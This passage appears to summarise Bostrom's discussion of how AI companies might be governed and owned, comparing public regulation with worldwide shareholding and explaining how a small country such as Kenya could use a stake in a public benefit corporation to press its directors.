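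Bostrom also considers an argument that shares hardly matter. If AI lets people settle the universe, an investor might end up with 1,000 galaxies, and could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. He doubts that this would reassure anyone now. The wealth may never come, rich people may become less generous, and a government that fears falling behind will find owning shares more reassuring than the promise of a future gift.

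### Control, profit and people outside the host country

Public rules and worldwide shareholding give different things to different people, and they can work together. Bostrom calls government rules "the other half of the picture".

| | Public rules | Worldwide shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Officials can stop or delay a model | Shareholders choose the board according to their votes, and the host government can still stop a model |
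| Profit | Stays with the existing owners, apart from taxes and fines | Goes to whoever can afford shares, after taxes |
| People outside the host country | Depend on their own government's power over its market | Can buy a claim on the profits, and sometimes votes |

Americans can at least vote for the people who appoint their regulators. Europeans have their own rules, and companies don't want to lose a market of 450 million people. A company might lose little revenue if Kenya banned its model, so countries with small markets would have to act together to get similar influence.

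Buying shares in a company like Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, would give a small country one inexpensive right. If such a company is listed, shareholders who own at least 2% of it or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, can sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose. Kenya's government could afford that stake. It would probably lose the suit, because the law protects directors who make informed decisions without a conflict of interest, but a court would have to consider its complaint. The shares wouldn't let Kenya challenge a US order that cut its citizens off from the company's AI.
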